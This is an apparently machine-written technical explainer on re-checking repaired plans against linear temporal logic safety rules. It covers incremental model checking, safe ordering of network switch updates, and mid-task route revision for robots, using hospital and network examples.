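# Re-checking repaired plans against temporal-logic safety constraints

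## Plans, temporal rules and the problem of small repairs

Formal verification is a family of methods for proving that a program, machine or plan obeys rules written in a mathematical language. Many of these rules concern the order of events, such as that a car must not enter a junction until the light turns green, or that a program must not open a file before the user has logged in. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard language for such rules. Vardi recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* that LTL grew out of the philosopher Arthur Prior's work on the logic of tenses in the 1950s, and that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli brought it to programs in 1977. By 1999 the chip maker Intel had its own tool for checking circuit designs against temporal rules.

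Usually, a team checks a robot's plan against the rules and the person responsible approves it before execution begins. The program that carries out the plan may then encounter an obstacle, such as a locked door, a failed machine or a road closure, that a small change would get around. Full re-verification would show whether the changed plan still obeys the rules, but it may take longer than the robot can wait, and a new approval may take even longer. The problem is to decide how much checking a small repair needs and whether passing that check can replace a new approval.

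### Plans, controllers and traces

A plan is a sequence or branching structure of actions meant to reach a goal. The simplest kind is a finite list of actions, which is the definition used in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for agents built on language models. A controller is a rule that picks the next action from what has happened so far, including what the environment does. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) represents a controller as a function from finite sequences of states to control inputs. A controller can therefore hold a robot back from corridor A until a trolley has passed, while a fixed list sends the robot in regardless. A repair changes part of a plan or controller and keeps the rest.

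Checking either one requires a model, a formal description of the system and its surroundings. The model is usually a transition system. *Incremental Control Synthesis for Robotics in the Presence of Temporal Logic Specifications* (Livingston, 2016) describes this as a set of states, some of them initial; a set of actions; a relation giving the moves that each action allows; and a labelling that assigns to every state the basic statements true in it. For a hospital robot, the states could be the places it can stand, with labels such as "the robot is in the ward". The sequence of labels along one execution is a trace. LTL formulas describe only traces, so if the labels leave out the robot's speed, no formula over those labels can limit it.

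### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula joins basic statements with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds operators for time. Vardi, in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*, defines what holds at each position i of a trace:

- X φ ("next") holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to but not including j.
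- F φ ("eventually") abbreviates true U φ: φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") abbreviates ¬F¬φ: φ holds now and at every later position.

A further operator, "weak until", drops the demand that ψ ever happens: φ W ψ means (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

Standard LTL describes infinite traces, so it suits an operating system, which can run indefinitely, better than a delivery round, which ends. Vardi handles finished executions by treating them as repeating their last state forever. Another option is LTL on finite traces, whose semantics *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026) sets out. In this logic, X φ is false at the last position because no next position exists. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) also lists a "weak next", which is true at the end of the trace. The choice of operator can change whether a plan passes a check. For example, if a rule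 requires the step after the isolation room to be a corridor, a plan that ends in the isolation room breaks the rule if it is written with "next" but satisfies it if it is written with "weak next".

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made these definitions precise by treating a property as a set of infinite executions. It is a safety property if every execution outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to an execution in the set. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls this beginning a bad prefix. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to an execution in the set.

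A program that watches the robot can report a broken safety rule at the moment of the breach, but it can never report that "the robot eventually reaches the ward" has been broken, because an unending execution always has more time. Safety rules alone are not enough either, since, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies all of them. A repair that simply parks the robot would therefore pass every safety check. The specification (the formal statement of what every execution must satisfy) also needs a liveness property to reject such a repair.

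Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In their example, the "until" formula φ U ψ combines the safety property that φ does not fail before ψ happens with the liveness property that ψ eventually happens.

### A rule for a hospital robot

Take a hospital with one rule: a robot that has been in the isolation room may not enter the ward until it has visited the cleaning station. In LTL:

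G(isolation → (¬ward W cleaning))

Whenever the robot is in the isolation room, it must from then on stay out of the ward until it visits the cleaning station, or forever if it never does. Schön and colleagues use the ordinary "until" to translate a similar instruction, which tells a robot that has been at a certain street to stay out of a parking lot until it reaches a certain house. In the hospital, ordinary "until" would also require the robot to visit the cleaning station, so a robot that broke down for good in a corridor before getting there would violate the rule. The hospital's rule only forbids something, so weak until fits, and the rule is a pure safety property.

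A three-state automaton can track the rule. It starts in *clean*, on the assumption that the robot had not been in the isolation room before the plan began. Visiting the isolation room moves it to *contaminated*. From there, visiting the cleaning station returns it to *clean*, visiting the ward moves it permanently to *violation*, and visiting any other place leaves the state unchanged.

The approved plan is "isolation room, corridor A, cleaning station, ward". Before the robot sets out, a porter reports that a bed is blocking the door of the cleaning station. Corridor A also opens onto the ward, so the planning program deletes the cleaning station from the plan.

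| Step | Approved plan | State after the step | Edited plan | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | isolation room | contaminated | isolation room | contaminated |
| 2 | corridor A | contaminated | corridor A | contaminated |
| 3 | cleaning station | clean | ward | violation |
| 4 | ward | clean | – | – |

The edited plan has the same goal as the approved one and contains only steps the hospital had already accepted. It is still a bad prefix, and cleaning the robot afterwards does not fix it. Swapping the last two steps of the approved plan would fail in the same way, even though the robot would visit all four places. A much larger edit can be harmless. The plan "isolation room, corridor B, lift, corridor C, cleaning station, ward" replaces one step with three new ones and never reaches *violation*. An edit's safety depends on whether it removes something a later step depends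 on, not on how many steps it changes. In this plan, entering the ward depended on the cleaning.

### Model checking by automata

A single list of steps is easy to check by running it through an automaton. A controller or a branching plan allows many executions, often infinitely many, and model checking decides whether all of them satisfy the specification. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (Vardi and Wolper, 1986) introduced the method that many tools still follow, which searches for one execution that violates the specification.

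The algorithm first negates the formula. For the hospital, the negation is equivalent to F(isolation ∧ (¬cleaning U ward)), which means that at some point the robot is in the isolation room and then reaches the ward with no cleaning in between. The algorithm then turns the negation into an automaton that accepts exactly the forbidden traces. Here it can use the three-state automaton, with *violation* as its accepting state. Negating the formula first saves work because it adds only one symbol, whereas complementing an automaton for infinite traces takes a lot of computation.

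Next the algorithm combines the automaton with the model, pairing model states with automaton states. Four places and three automaton states give at most twelve pairs, and corridor A occurs in several of them. The robot may walk into the ward from "corridor A, clean" but not from "corridor A, contaminated". Whether a shortcut is acceptable therefore depends on where the robot has been as well as on the map, so a repair made during execution must start from the automaton state already reached.

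The last step is to search for an accepting state that is reachable from the start and lies on a loop. This works because Büchi automata, the automata used for infinite traces, accept a trace if some run on it passes through accepting states infinitely often. If the algorithm finds such a state, the path to it and the loop together form a counterexample, an execution that breaks the rule. Otherwise, every execution of the model satisfies the specification. For a safety rule like the hospital's, the algorithm only needs to check whether *violation* is reachable.

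### What a check costs, and what synthesis costs

Vardi gives the running time as O(|M| · 2^O(|φ|)), where |M| is the size of the model and |φ| is the length of the formula. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) treats this bound as reasonable because specifications are usually short. The hospital rule needs only three automaton states, far below the worst case. In practice, the size of the model tends to be the bigger problem. Ten components with ten states each can combine into ten billion states, and even a running time linear in that number is long.

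The problem does not arise for a fixed list of steps, because its model is a single path. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (2012) proves that many processors can share this kind of check efficiently. Fully re-verifying a four-step delivery plan takes less time than deciding whether to skip the check, so there is no good reason to skip it. Reusing results from the earlier check is worthwhile for controllers and for large models with many possible executions.

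Synthesis, which computes a controller from the specification, is harder than checking one. Vardi describes it as an infinite game in which the program must satisfy the formula whatever the environment does. Some traces satisfy "Corridor A is always free", but no controller can guarantee it, because no controller can stop visitors from standing in the corridor. For full LTL, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and essentially no algorithm can do better in the worst case. Ignoring constants, a formula of length five contributes a factor of 2^5 = 32 to the time for checking, and 2^32, about 4.3 billion, to the time for synthesis.

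Engineers therefore often restrict themselves to GR(1), a fragment of LTL made of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. According to *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026), synthesis then takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states in the game, though that number grows exponentially with the number of variables. This difference in computing time is one reason to patch an existing controller and check the patch. Another way to avoid the heavy computation is to use a shield, a component that corrects forbidden actions during execution.

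### Plan, model and specification

People use "a small fix" to mean a change to the plan, the model or the specification. The plan changes when the robot takes corridor B instead of corridor A. The model changes when the hospital learns something about the world, for instance that the cleaning station has run out of disinfectant, so a visit no longer cleans anything. The specification changes when the infection-control team exempts robots that carry only sealed containers.

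Each calls for a different response. If the plan changes, the new plan needs to be checked against the existing model and rule. If the model changes, a plan can become invalid without being altered. For example, "isolation room, corridor A, cleaning station, ward" passes the check even if the cleaning station has no disinfectant, until someone corrects the station's label in the model. If the specification changes, a plan may pass only because the rule has become weaker. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) belongs to a line of work that deliberately adapts the specification, where the first step is to establish who agreed to the new rule, before checking the plan.

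Real repairs often mix these changes. The bed in front of the cleaning station is new information about the world, and the step was deleted in response to it. Livingston distinguishes changes to the robot's possible moves from changes to the goals it must keep reaching. Both may arrive during execution, from sensor data or from a human operator. In GR(1), one formula contains both the possible moves and the goals, so an edit to it can represent either a blocked corridor or a relaxed goal, and the reviewer has to find out which.

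### Three claims that a passed check might support

If a repaired plan passes, someone might conclude that the repair breaks no written rule, that it is safe, or that the person who approved the original would have approved it too.

Model checking proves that the repaired plan breaks no written rule within the model. Whether the real robot follows those rules depends on how accurately the model represents the building.

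A repaired plan can pass the check and still be unsafe if the rules don't express what their writers meant or don't cover the harms that matter. Even short rules can be wrong. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), which still allows the robot to visit the office first, provided that it goes there again after the kitchen. The correct version adds ¬office U kitchen. Automatic translation does not remove the difficulty. On one benchmark in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

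A repair can pass the check and still be one the approver would have rejected, because nobody wrote down all of the approver's reasons. The detour through corridor B satisfies the hospital's rule, but it may take a noisy robot past the intensive-care beds at night, and the head nurse who signed off corridor A may have chosen it to avoid this. The check can also reject a repair the approver would have accepted. If staff disinfected the isolation room last week and it has stood empty since, the nurse might gladly let the robot go straight from there to the ward, but the check would still return a violation.

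## Network updates: re-checking only the states a change can affect

A four-step delivery plan is so quick to check that there is no need to reuse old results. A large computer network is harder to check because it can have over a thousand switches, and its operators change it while traffic is flowing. In a software-defined network, a central program sends each switch a table of rules for forwarding packets. The program can replace only one table at a time, so the network passes through intermediate configurations when traffic is moved to a new route. These configurations can lose packets or let them past a firewall even if the old and new configurations are both correct.

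*Efficient Synthesis of Network Updates* (McClurg, Hojjat and colleagues, 2014) presents a tool that searches for a safe order of changes. The operator supplies the old and new configurations and an LTL formula that every packet's path must satisfy throughout the update. The tool returns a sequence of switch updates or reports that it found none. During the search, it has to check many networks that differ from each other in a single switch.

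In their example, traffic from host H1 to host H3 passes through the switches T1, A1, C1, A3 and T3. The operator wants to take C1 down for maintenance and use C2 instead. A1 needs a new table that sends packets to C2, and C2 needs one that passes them on to A3. If A1 changes first, packets arrive at C2 before it has a rule for them. In a simulation, this order lost every test packet for a time, while changing C2 first kept the connection up.

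### A graph without loops

The tool models the network as a Kripke structure, a transition system without named actions. Each state consists of the switch and port a packet has reached and its traffic class, meaning the header values that determine how switches handle it. Edges lead to the states that the forwarding tables allow next. A packet that leaves the network or is dropped by a switch stays in its last state forever, so that state has an edge to itself. McClurg and colleagues call it a sink state. The tool rejects any configuration that sends packets round in a loop, so the graph has no other cycles and the checker can work backwards from the sinks.

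Each state has a label that records which parts of the formula can hold together on a path from that state. To build the label, the checker lists the formula's subformulas and their negations. A maximally consistent set contains exactly one of each pair ψ and ¬ψ and respects the meaning of "and" and "or". The label contains every such set whose formulas all hold on a single path from the state. It stores sets rather than single formulas because one path might satisfy F a and another F b, with no path satisfying both.

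A sink has only one path, which repeats the same state, so X φ reduces to φ and φ U ψ reduces to ψ. At any other state, a set M belongs to the label if its basic statements match those true in the state and some successor has a set M′ in its label that fits M. For "until", fitting means that M contains φ U ψ exactly when either M contains ψ, or M contains φ and M′ contains φ U ψ. The network passes if every set in the label of every entry state contains the whole formula. If a set does not, the checker follows the successor sets that justified it to get a counterexample.

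### Relabelling after a change

A state's label depends only on its own basic statements and its successors' labels. When a switch gets a new table, the checker therefore starts by recomputing the labels of states whose outgoing edges changed, then works backwards towards the entry points. It continues from a state to its predecessors only if that state's label changed.

The maintenance example shows how little re-checking can involve. For one traffic class, from H1 to H3, the model has one state per switch, and the property is F T3, meaning that every packet eventually reaches T3. Each state has a single path, so its label can be written as "arrives" if F T3 holds and "lost" if it does not. An asterisk marks a label that the checker computes in that column.

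| State | Old network | A1 changed first | C2 changed first | C2 changed, then A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (entry) | arrives* | lost* | arrives | arrives |
| A1 | arrives* | lost* | arrives | arrives* |
| C1 | arrives* | arrives | arrives | arrives |
| C2 | lost* | lost | arrives* | arrives |
| A3 | arrives* | arrives | arrives | arrives |
| T3 | arrives* | arrives | arrives | arrives |
| Labels computed | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

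If A1 changes first, its new successor is C2, which is labeled "lost", so A1 and then T1 also become "lost". Since packets enter at T1, the check fails after recomputing two labels, with the counterexample "T1, A1, then C2 forever". If C2 changes first, its label becomes "arrives", and the check stops because no switch sends packets to C2 yet. When A1 changes next, its label stays the same, so T1 doesn't need to be re-checked. The safe order requires computing two labels in total, whereas two full checks would require twelve.

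McClurg and colleagues use this early stop in a worked example, but their formal definition recomputes every ancestor of a changed state, which would add T1 to the last column. They give the running time as O(|ancestors(U)| · 2^|φ|), where U is the set of changed states. This is the bound for a full check with the number of ancestors in place of the model's size. The saving therefore depends on where the change is. In the old network, a change at T3 would affect five of the six labels, because almost every state leads there. They also prove that the incremental check passes exactly when the changed network satisfies the formula.

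### Searching for a safe order

The tool labels the whole graph once, then changes one switch at a time. After each change it re-checks incrementally and either goes on to another switch or backtracks. A counterexample also rules out configurations the tool has not tried yet. The path through T1, A1 and C2 failed because A1 had its new table while C2 still had its old one. Every configuration with that combination will fail, whichever tables the switches elsewhere have, so the tool skips them all. The failure also shows that C2 must change before A1. A solver collects such ordering constraints, and the search ends early if they contradict one another.

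Checking each configuration separately is not enough, because a packet can enter the network under one configuration and leave under another. Suppose an operator moves traffic from the route T1, A1, C1, A3, T3 to the route T1, A2, C1, A4, T3, and every packet must pass through A2 or A3, which filter out malicious traffic. Both routes obey the rule. But if T1 and C1 change in quick succession, a packet that T1 sent to A1 under its old table may reach C1 after the change and go on to A4, missing both filters. Waiting between changes until every packet already in the network has left prevents this. Each packet then follows a single configuration, so checking the configurations one by one is enough. Many of these waits are unnecessary, and in one of the largest tests a final clean-up step removed 1,397 of 1,399.

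The soundness theorem guarantees that any sequence the tool returns leads to the new configuration and keeps the property true throughout. The completeness theorem guarantees that the tool will find a sequence if there is one that changes each switch at most once and waits between changes. A reported failure therefore does not rule out a safe sequence with smaller steps. The team built cases with no safe order for replacing whole tables, and the tool solved them by changing individual rules, for networks of up to 1,000 switches. Both theorems assume that switches and links do not fail, and the model leaves out switches that rewrite packet headers.

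The guarantee covers only the property the operator wrote down. An older method, two-phase update, tags each packet on entry so that it follows either only the old rules or only the new ones. This preserves every safety property that both configurations satisfy, including those nobody thought to write down, but switches may have to store twice as many rules. An ordered update avoids this extra storage but allows routes that belong to neither configuration. In the filtering example, packets travel for a while along T1, A2, C1, A3, T3. Whoever approved the two configurations might have objected to that route, as with the hospital robot's detour through corridor B.

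### How much time reuse saves

The evaluation used 261 real wide-area networks from the Topology Zoo collection and two kinds of artificial network, FatTree and Small-World. Each test moved traffic between random pairs of nodes from one path to another. The properties required traffic to reach its destination, pass a given switch on the way, or pass several switches in order. McClurg and colleagues compared their checker with NuSMV, a general-purpose model checker; NetPlumber, an incremental network checker; and a "batch" version of their own checker that relabels the whole graph every time. The table gives the average speed-up of the whole search.

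| Compared with | Topology Zoo | FatTree | Small-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuSMV | 447× | 465× | 4,485× |
| Batch version | 4.3× | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| NetPlumber | 6.4× | 4.9× | 17.2× |

Only the comparison with the batch version isolates the effect of reuse, and it shows a speedup of roughly four to twelve times. Most of the speed advantage over NuSMV must come from using a checker specialised for loop-free graphs. The NetPlumber figures also somewhat overstate the new tool's advantage, because NetPlumber returns no counterexamples, which leaves the search less to learn from. When both tools ran the same queries on Small-World networks, the advantage fell to 2.74 times. In the largest tests, with up to 1,015 switches to change, the search took at most 129 seconds.

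### What a kept result depends on

Relabelling is safe because the checker has a record of everything that a label depends on. In general, a kept result is sound only if everything it depends on is recorded and unchanged. The same condition applies to certificates stored with a controller and to proofs about neural networks.

Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, prove a version of it for chip and software designs that a language-model agent proposes and revises. They keep definitions, assumptions, statements and proofs as nodes in a dependency graph. After a change, the checker goes through every altered node and everything that depends on one, directly or indirectly, taking premises before conclusions. According to their theorem, every result, kept or new, then follows from the revised assumptions, provided that:

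- the graph has no cycles;
- the record of dependencies is complete;
- the checker re-checks every affected node in its revised form;
- it accepts no result whose premises it has not accepted.

A complete record can be hard to achieve. Suppose that A1 and A3 both consult a shared list of blocked addresses, and an engineer edits the list to solve a problem at A1. If the record connects the list only to A1, the checker recomputes A1 and T1 but keeps the old label of A3, which may now be dropping packets. The incremental check then passes despite a fault that a full check would have found. Storing the dependency inside the result can avoid such gaps. *Incremental Bounded Model Checking for Embedded Software (extended version)* (Schrammel, Kroening and colleagues, 2014) relies on a solver that does this: any clause it derives from a temporary assumption contains that assumption, and has no further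 effect once the assumption is withdrawn. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) deals with running systems that have no such record, where the only evidence may be a stream of observed actions, with no list of changes and no known boundary around the changed part.

Even with a good record, the saving may be small. On a matrix-multiplication program that Ding and Shang refined in five steps, each building on earlier steps that stayed the same, reuse cut solver queries from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times faster. On seven revisions by an agent, checking was only 1.25 times faster. Keeping unaffected nodes reduced the total time only from 10.74 to 10.56 seconds, because the edits invalidated one large node. The rest of the gain came from recognising identical solver queries inside that node.

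### Why cycles and liveness make reuse harder

McClurg and colleagues' checker and Ding and Shang's theorem both require graphs without cycles. A patrolling robot keeps returning to the same states, so its model has cycles, and a label in it can depend on itself.

After the network update finishes, packets travel along T1, A1, C2, A3, T3, and all these states have the label "arrives". Suppose that a faulty change then makes C2 send packets back to A1, and that the tool does not reject loops. C2's only successor is now A1, which still has the label "arrives", so C2 gets the same label as before. Each of these two labels is now justified only by the other, but the check passes because neither has changed, even though packets circle between A1 and C2 forever.

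A labeling is a fixed point if every state's label agrees with those of its successors, and a graph with cycles can have several fixed points. For a liveness property such as F T3, the correct one is the least fixed point, which has the fewest "arrives" labels, so a wrong one can only pass states that should fail. For a safety property, the correct one is the greatest fixed point, which has the most "safe" labels, so a wrong one can only fail states that should pass. In the hospital, a checker that carelessly reuses old labels might accept a repair under which the robot never completes its delivery, or reject one that keeps a contaminated robot out of the ward.

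In *Incremental Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus* (1994), Sokolsky and Smolka published what was, to their knowledge, the first incremental model-checking algorithm. It handles cycles. For a liveness property, it provisionally withdraws labels that may be supported only by each other, works out the consequences, and restores those that have independent support. On a standard scheduling benchmark with ten processes, the first check took 18.90 seconds and the re-check after a change took 0.01 seconds. On a long chain of states, however, adding one transition caused provisional changes along the whole chain and back, and the re-check took about 75% longer than the original check. Sokolsky and Smolka also proved that no algorithm that keeps only local information between runs can bound the time for a re-check by the size of the change alone.

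Swamy and Brayton's *Incremental Formal Design Verification* showed for hardware the same year that re-checking a model is harder after adding edges than after removing them. A liveness violation is a cycle that the system can reach and then repeat forever. Removing edges cannot create one, so after a removal their algorithm searches only the states already known to lead to such a cycle. A new edge can close a cycle through states that were harmless before, so the search must also cover every state that leads to the edge or is reachable from it. Over a series of changes to four designs, the method was between 1.6 and 12 times faster than checking from scratch.

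If a repair only takes moves away from a verified controller and leaves at least one in every state, the controller's LTL properties need no new check, because every remaining execution was already checked.

### From state graphs to programs

In software, a programmer edits text, not a graph, so a tool first has to work out which executions the edit affects. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2026) reviews several approaches. Extreme model checking follows the old proof through the new program and begins a fresh search where the proof no longer applies. Regression model checking saves the state graph of the old version, identifies the parts whose behaviour the edit could alter, and skips the others. The tool eVolCheck stores a summary of each function that overestimates what the function can do. If an edited function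 still fits its summary, the check ends; otherwise, the tool refines the summary or moves up to the function's callers.

*A Syntactic-Semantic Approach to Incremental Verification* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2018) sets out the framework for the syntax-driven method, which uses the program's syntax tree. The tree represents how statements nest, and the tool computes each node's value from the values of its children. After an edit, the tool rebuilds the smallest subtree that contains the change. If the value at the top of that subtree has not changed, the check is over. Otherwise, only the nodes between there and the root need new values. This applies the same relabelling rule to a tree, which has no cycles.

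The 2026 version verifies programs in a subset of C, and its speed depends heavily on annotations specifying what each function requires and guarantees. With annotations, a proof about a calling function relies on the called function's guarantee, not its code, so the proof still holds after an edit that preserves the guarantee. Bianculli and colleagues measured an average speed-up of 23 times for annotated programs made of independent functions, and 5.4 times when they added a function that called all the others. On 41 edited versions of an avionics program without such annotations, the average speed-up was 1.27 times. Verification of that program runs from beginning to end, and an edit can affect everything after it. In one version, whose behaviour diverged from the original within the first 1% of the run, the incremental check took practically as long as a full one.

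## Robot routes: revising a plan halfway through an LTL task

Unlike an edited program, which usually restarts from the beginning, a robot that changes its route midway has already carried out part of its plan, and the LTL rules apply to that part too.

Suppose a hospital robot has just left the isolation room and is about to follow the route "corridor A, cleaning station, ward" when staff close corridor A. Corridor B also opens onto the ward, so a route planner that uses only the map and the destination proposes "corridor B, ward". Under the hospital's rule, a robot that has been in the isolation room may not enter the ward until it has visited the cleaning station. The robot's visit to the isolation room has already put the rule's automaton in *contaminated*. A checker that treats the new route as a complete plan starts the automaton in *clean* instead, and it reports no violation because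 the new route doesn't include the isolation room.

| Step | Checked as a new plan | Checked from the state already reached |
|---|---|---|
| before the change | clean | contaminated |
| corridor B | clean | contaminated |
| ward | clean | violation |

The longer route "corridor B, lift, corridor C, cleaning station, ward" passes the check from either state. To tell the two routes apart, the checker needs only the automaton state, not the full list of past steps, because any two histories that end in the same state allow the same continuations.

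### A map that includes the rule

*Revising Motion Planning under Linear Temporal Logic Specifications in Partially Known Workspaces* (Guo, Johansson and Dimarogonas, 2013) describes how to plan routes for a robot that discovers walls and obstacles as it moves. The method searches a product automaton, a graph whose states are pairs ⟨π, q⟩ of a place π on the map and a state q of the specification's automaton. An edge leads from ⟨π, q⟩ to ⟨π′, q′⟩ if the robot can move from π to π′ and the automaton can move from q to q′ on reading the label of π′.

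Guo and colleagues want an execution that satisfies the formula, so they skip the negation that a model checker applies. An accepting path can always take the form of a prefix followed by a cycle. The robot follows the prefix once to reach an accepting state, then forever repeats the cycle, which returns to that state. For a patrol robot, the prefix leads to the start of its round and the cycle is the round. A delivery fits the same form if the robot stays in the ward afterwards.

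Their example is a surveillance task:

GF a₁ ∧ GF a₂ ∧ GF a₃ ∧ G¬a₄

The robot must visit regions A, B and C infinitely often (a₁, a₂ and a₃) and never enter a region occupied by an obstacle (a₄). The formula doesn't list the occupied regions, so when the robot finds an obstacle, it changes a label in the model and the specification stays the same. If the formula had named the regions to avoid, each new obstacle would have required an approved change to the specification.

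### From a sensor reading to a new route

A sensor reading can add a connection between two places, remove one, or change a place's label. Each change can affect several edges of the product, since every place appears in the product once for each automaton state. When staff close corridor A, the method deletes the edges into all of its copies. If the cleaning station runs out of disinfectant, its label changes, and the edge from "corridor A, contaminated" to "cleaning station, clean" now leads to "cleaning station, contaminated". Guo and colleagues edit the product directly because it can be exponentially large in the length of the formula, so rebuilding it can take a lot of computation.

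They prove that the old route remains valid exactly when it contains none of the deleted edges, so re-checking it only requires comparing its edges with the list of deleted ones. A new connection may offer a shorter route, but it cannot invalidate the old one, because the robot needs only one valid route. In Swamy and Brayton's hardware designs, added edges rather than deleted ones could create a violation, because every possible execution had to obey the specification.

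If the route contains a deleted edge from x to y, the method repairs it as follows:

1. It searches from x for a path to any later state on the same part of the old route, prefix or cycle.
2. If it finds one, it inserts this "bridge" and keeps the rest of the route.
3. Otherwise, it searches from x for a new path to an accepting state and a cycle back to that state.
4. It repeats these steps until the route contains no deleted edges.

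The bridge connects pairs of places and rule states, so it cannot lose the rule state. In the hospital, the product has no edge from "corridor B, contaminated" to "ward, clean", so the search has to go through the lift and corridor C before rejoining the old route at "cleaning station, clean".

Guo and colleagues state that the algorithm always finds a valid route if one exists, but their proof doesn't cover the case where the search in step 3 finds nothing. That search starts at x, which may be well ahead of the robot. Suppose the robot is still in the isolation room and its route goes through a one-way door into corridor A. If the far end of corridor A is now closed, a search starting in that corridor finds no way out, although the robot could still take corridor B. Searching again from the robot's current state would cover this case.

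The method also assumes that the robot learns about a place before first going there, and about a connection before first using it, so new information doesn't invalidate steps it has already executed. Suppose staff discover that the disinfectant had already run out when the robot visited the cleaning station. The recorded state *clean* is then wrong, and the algorithm would try to reroute a step the robot has already taken. The planner would instead have to run the automaton through the corrected history and continue from *contaminated*. The method further assumes that the surroundings are static, so the robot's information about each connection or label changes at most once, when it learns the truth. The model therefore doesn't cover doors that open and close during the day.

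In two simulations, the method finished all computations within one second on a desktop computer. In the larger one, a robot on a 6 × 6 grid started with a map that showed no obstacles. The automaton had four states, so the product had 144. The first batch of readings reported two walls and six obstacles, which deleted 324 edges, and repairing the route took ten searches for a bridge. A second batch required 13 searches. The other simulation had 12 regions and 48 product states. Its first update deleted 71 edges and required two searches, while two later updates deleted 32 edges each, none of them on the route. Guo and colleagues didn't time replanning from scratch, which might also have been fast on graphs this small. In the worst case, each search for a bridge can cover the whole graph, so a repair with many gaps could take longer than a single new search.

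### Valid routes and optimal routes

A bridge makes the route valid again but not necessarily short. The search accepts the first connection it finds, and the robot may travel all the way to the blockage before it leaves the old route. *LTL-D\** (Ren, Miller and colleagues, 2024) finds the cheapest route after every change by applying D\* Lite, a standard robot navigation algorithm, to the product automaton.

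D* Lite stores an estimate of the cost of reaching the goal from each state. It computes a second estimate from the costs of the state's outgoing edges and the estimates stored at its successors. When an edge changes, the two estimates may differ. The algorithm then corrects the stored value and passes the change back to the state's predecessors, until it has determined the lowest-cost route from the robot's current state. This resembles the relabelling of network states, with costs in place of labels. If a stored cost has become too low, the algorithm first sets it to infinity, so that two states in a cycle cannot keep outdated values by computing them from each other.

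In the product, one place can have several distances to the same destination. If every move in the hospital counts as 1, the distance to the ward is 1 from "corridor B, clean" but 4 from "corridor B, contaminated".

An LTL route also needs a cycle, which D* Lite doesn't search for. Ren and colleagues therefore add a copy of each accepting state and connect the state's predecessors to the copy, so the shortest path from the state to its copy is the shortest cycle through that state. A second search then finds the accepting state that minimizes the length of the path to it plus β times the length of its cycle. The weight β sets how much the repeated part matters, and was 10 in the experiments.

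In these experiments, a robot had to visit four locations repeatedly in a fixed order on grids of up to 100 × 100 cells. It knew where the walls were, but could detect other obstacles only from a neighbouring cell. The largest product had 320,000 states and about 2.4 million transitions. The comparison included local revision, as in Guo and colleagues' method, and a new search from the robot's current state using Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

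| Method | Route it returns | Approximate computing time relative to a new search |
|---|---|---|
| New search with Dijkstra's algorithm | cheapest on the known map | 1 |
| LTL-D* | cheapest on the known map | 1/100 |
| Local revision | valid, often longer | 1/1,000 |

LTL-D* saved more travel time over local revision as maps got larger. For a robot that spends minutes driving and fractions of a second computing, the better route may well be worth the extra computation. But local revision keeps most of the old route, so whoever approved that route has to review only the detour. LTL-D* may switch to a completely different route because its cost is slightly lower, and that cost includes noise outside the intensive-care unit only if someone has added it. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, describes a relative of D* Lite that handles several costs at once. After each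 change, it updates a set of routes, none of which is worse than another on every cost. A nurse could then choose between a fast route and a quiet one.

### When no route satisfies the specification

LTL-D* can also return a route when the task has become impossible. It extends the product with edges that the specification's automaton doesn't allow, and penalizes each by the number of basic statements that would have to be different for the move to be legal. It then looks for the route with the lowest total penalty, using travel cost only to break ties. In one simulation, a drone had to collect boxes from four rooms, but a closed door blocked access to the last. The drone delivered the other three boxes and then hovered in place.

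The same calculation gives a worse result in the hospital. Suppose the robot is contaminated, the cleaning station is out of reach, and the specification consists of the hygiene rule and "eventually reach the ward". If the robot drives straight into the ward, only the statement that it has visited the cleaning station is false. If it gives up the delivery, two statements are false, because the automaton accepts only after registering both a cleaning and an arrival in the ward. The route with the lowest penalty therefore takes a contaminated robot to the patients. Some earlier planners that Ren and colleagues cite distinguish hard constraints from soft ones, and the hospital would need to make its hygiene rule one of the hard ones. A route with any penalty has failed the check, so only someone with the authority to waive the rule can approve it.

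### Later planners and the case for starting over

*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025), from the research group that developed LTL-D*, applies the method to teams of robots that share out deliveries. The researchers found that building the product took most of the planning time. With 1,000 points on the map, the product had about 20,500 states, and doubling the number of points roughly doubled the construction time. The system edits the existing product when a robot meets an obstacle, but assigning new tasks changes the formula, so the robot has to build a new product. A planner can easily lose the rule state at that point, because a new automaton starts in its initial state, which for the hospital rule is *clean*.

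If the map is unknown at the start, the planner can build the product gradually. In *Temporal-Logic-Aware Frontier-Based Exploration* (2026), the robot adds product states as it discovers the labels of new places. When it can't reach an accepting state, it explores the edge of the known area. It plans its path there in the product too, so it can avoid the "trash states" that mark a violation.

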